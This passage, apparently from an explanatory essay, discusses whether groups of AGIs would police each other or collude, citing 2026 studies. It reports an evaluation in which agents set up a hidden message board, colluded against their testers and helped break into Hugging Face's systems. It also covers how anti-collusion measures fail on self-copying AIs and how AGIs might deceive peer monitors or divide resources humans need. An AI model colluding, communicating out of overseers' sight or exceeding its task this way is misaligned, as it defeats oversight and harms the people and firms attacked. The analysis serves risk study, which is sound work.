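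| Ten copies that all make the same choice | 5% |

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that a single AGI with an incentive to seize power could destabilise the whole system, which would put us closer to the second row. Nobody has proved this. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) offers some evidence for the more hopeful third row. In its simulations, which begin with random computer code, programs that copy themselves emerge and, over time, steal less energy from each other. Some cooperative programs become fast enough to interrupt a program that is stealing and overwrite its code. But these programs are tiny, and a market might not make the caring AGIs the fastest.

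Larger groups of language models have done worse. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates people switching to whichever AI strategies earn the most. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate in every game, and everyone got poor results.

Real agents have also cooperated against the people testing them. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in summer 2026 that gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks. The agents found a shared system and used it as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents refused or held back, but they didn't stop the others.

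People could try to break up such alliances with the methods they use against price-fixing companies, such as fines, audits and leniency for members who confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) explains why these would be harder to use on AIs. An agent can copy or modify itself with almost no effort, so penalizing one version may achieve little. AIs can also adapt faster than regulators can respond.

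AGIs might be better than people at policing other AGIs, since they could work at the same speed. They would first need to know which of their peers to trust. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes simulated agents that estimate what others want and how much they care about anyone else. A capable AGI might be able to fool agents that make such estimates.

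Even agents that kept each other in check might protect only themselves. Enslavers lived among equals who could have shamed or punished them, but who often owned people too. A group of AGIs could likewise prevent any member from dominating the rest and still divide among themselves the land and energy that humans need. They would have a reason to stop this only if enough of them cared about humans or still needed them.
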